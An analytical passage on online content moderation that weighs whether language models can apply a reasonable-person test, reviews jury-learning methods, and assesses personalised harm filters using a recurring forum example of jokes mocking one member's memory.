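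### Can a model stand in for the reasonable person?

Software can record that the target has reported a post and finds it degrading, so the perception half of the test doesn't need a model. The model has to apply the outside half, and there is some evidence on whether it can.

Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, repeated three studies of ordinary people's judgements with up to twelve language models in place of the participants. The models usually played invented Americans, each with an age, income, politics and personality, who as a group roughly matched the US population. Each judgement was made in a fresh session, so a model could not compare versions of a story and infer the experiment's purpose.

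In one study of negligence, participants read about accidents that a precaution could have prevented. The precautions varied in how common and how expensive they were. On a 21-point scale, participants rated the person who skipped a common precaution about 5 points more negligent than the person who skipped a rare one. Cost made no significant difference, although legal textbooks emphasise it. Most models playing invented characters followed the same pattern but less strongly, and the closest shifted by 2.6 points. Without a character, the closest model shifted by 4.6 points, although on average the characters made the models slightly more like people.

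The study of hidden charges had mixed results. In the study, a customer discovered a $2.99 fee that the seller had denied but the fine print allowed. Most of the twelve models came within one standard deviation of the average layperson on whether a court would enforce the fee, half did on whether it was fair, and about four did on whether the customer had consented. That margin is generous because about two-thirds of individual laypeople would normally fall within it.

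The models did worst on consent obtained by deception. People saw more consent when a shop assistant lied about whether a purchase earned reward points, which the customer cared about, than when he lied about what was in the box, which the customer didn't care about. Six of the nine models ranked the two cases the other way round. Arbel emphasises the models that matched people and suggests they have learned a general sense of reasonableness, but he treats the results as exploratory because, with so many models, some will match by chance. The models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

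A model's weak reaction to repetition matters more for moderation than Arbel's emphasis on direction would suggest. Suppose a forum removes any joke rated above 12 out of 21 for how degrading it is to its target, and people rate a single joke at 9 and the twelfth in a series at 14. If the model's rating rises by only 2.6 points instead of 5, it will rate the twelfth joke at 11.6 and leave it up, even though its rating moved in the right direction. The forum could correct for this by asking some of its members to rate a few dozen series of posts and adjusting the threshold until the model's decisions match theirs.

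Arbel also notes that models lean towards majority opinion and, once trained, don't keep up with changing attitudes. He recommends using them as a reference for judges, like a dictionary, rather than as judges. Even perfect predictions of opinion wouldn't be enough, because common opinion and reasonable opinion can differ. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable care but never defines it, since a whole trade may neglect an obvious precaution. If nearly everyone on the forum laughs at jokes about dementia, a model that follows their views perfectly will permit the jokes, and somebody still has to decide whether the forum should accept that.

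### Choosing the jury

Other methods let the operator choose whose opinion the model predicts. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues trained a model on the individual ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The operator then specifies a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system fills the seats with simulated raters who fit that description and combines their predicted verdicts. When human moderators chose juries, they tended to choose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications.

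The choice of jury can easily decide the case. For example, the model might predict that 70% of people with a chronic illness will see mockery in the Grandma post, compared with 30% of other people.

| Jurors with a chronic illness | Other jurors | Predicted share who see mockery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 40% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 60% |

With a majority rule, the post stays up under the first jury and comes down under the last, although the predictions are the same in both. Developers of an ordinary classifier also make this choice when they recruit raters and let the majority decide, but they may never notice. With jury learning, the forum can publish the composition of its jury, and members can argue about it. But the jury can only include the kinds of people whom the researchers recruited and asked about, and few collections of ratings record whether a rater is ill.

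Fleisig and colleagues' method automates part of the choice. It first predicts which group a statement might harm, then estimates how members of that group would rate the statement. Somebody has already decided that the targeted group's opinion should count most, and the system has to identify the right group. For the Grandma post, it would probably pick older women, but the target's complaint is about her memory, and she may not be old.

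None of these panels, real or simulated, can take the eleven earlier posts into account unless the forum provides them. If it does, the prediction becomes less reliable, because the raters in the training data judged short comments without that kind of history. An LLM moderator handles long threads better, but its judgments don't come from a jury that anyone has chosen. The forum could use both and have a person review the cases where they disagree.

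### Remedies that change only her view

The outside test protects the author from losing his post because of one person's unusual reaction. The test is unnecessary when the remedy affects only the complainant, so a member can hide any post from her own screen without having to justify it.

Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built a filter of this kind. It keeps a profile for each user, with thresholds for ten features of a post, such as insult, humiliation and violence. Several copies of GPT-4.1-mini, playing experts such as a linguist and a psychologist, examine each post in light of the profile. Another copy sometimes plays the user herself, and a final one decides whether to hide the post. When the user flags a post that scores below her threshold on some feature, the system lowers the threshold:

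New threshold = (1 − *a*) × old threshold + *a* × the post's score

Here *a* falls from about 0.3 for a new user to 0.1 after a hundred ratings. If a user with a humiliation threshold of 0.50 and an *a* of 0.26 flags a post that scores 0.30, her threshold drops to about 0.45.

The researchers tested how well the filter predicted the individual ratings of 100 people who had rated comments for an existing dataset. A filter with the same settings for everyone had a macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over hateful and neutral posts) of 61.8%. A single model with access to the person's profile scored 74.5%, and the full system scored 81.5%. The paper's headline claim of an accuracy improvement of "up to 32%" is the relative increase from 61.8% to 81.5%, which is about 20 percentage points.

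Even that may overstate the benefit of personalising. BERTweet, an older classifier that makes the same decision for everyone, scored 80.5% on the same dataset, although it was presumably tested against one shared label per comment rather than each person's own. The full system also hides too much. It caught 750 of the 752 comments that people considered hateful, but flagged 311 of the 950 that they didn't, or about a third. Gajewska and colleagues defend this as the safer error. That is reasonable for hate speech from strangers, but less so on a small forum, where a third of the harmless conversation would be hidden.

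The filter would not work well for the target of the Grandma post, and blocking the author would suit her better. A joke about a map might score only 0.05 for humiliation, because the words are innocent. If she starts with a threshold of 0.50 and flags all twelve jokes and nothing else, her threshold will fall to about 0.06. The system describes anyone with a threshold below 0.15 to its experts as "extremely sensitive", so it would hide mild remarks by anyone, although she objects only to one man's jokes about one subject.

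Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's browser extension makes finer changes. It can blur part of a post, rewrite a sentence or redraw a photograph, and it marks what it has altered. People who tried it while browsing Reddit reported feeling safer and more in control, and could take part in communities they had been avoiding. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh also point out that some harassers take pride in being blocked, and that people who block a harasser can no longer see whether the harasser is becoming more dangerous.

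These tools suit harms that consist in the reader's own reaction. If someone with a phobia never sees the centipede, he isn't harmed. The same goes for the pregnancy announcement and probably for the friendly greeting with the slur. But mockery also has an audience. If the forum hides the Grandma post from its target, the other members still read it. They may join in, stop taking her questions seriously, or mention the joke to her in another thread, where only she won't understand it. A filter does even less against a post that contains her home address or a fake sexual video of her.

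A forum can separate the two kinds of case by asking whether the harm would remain if the complainant never saw the post. If it would, a filter can spare her some distress but can't replace a decision about the post itself. Gajewska and colleagues warn that personal filters can shift the work of staying safe from the platform to the victim. They want platforms to keep enforcing a common minimum standard, and suggest that users could subscribe to filters that trusted organisations maintain, so that no one has to read and label abuse to train their own filter.

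Filters can also undermine the other protections. If the target must report a post herself, a post that the filter hides from her stays up because she doesn't know to report it. It also wouldn't meet a test that requires her to perceive it as degrading, unless the moderator finds that the author meant to humiliate her. The filter should therefore keep a list of hidden posts that she or a friend she has chosen can open when she feels able to, with a button to report each post.
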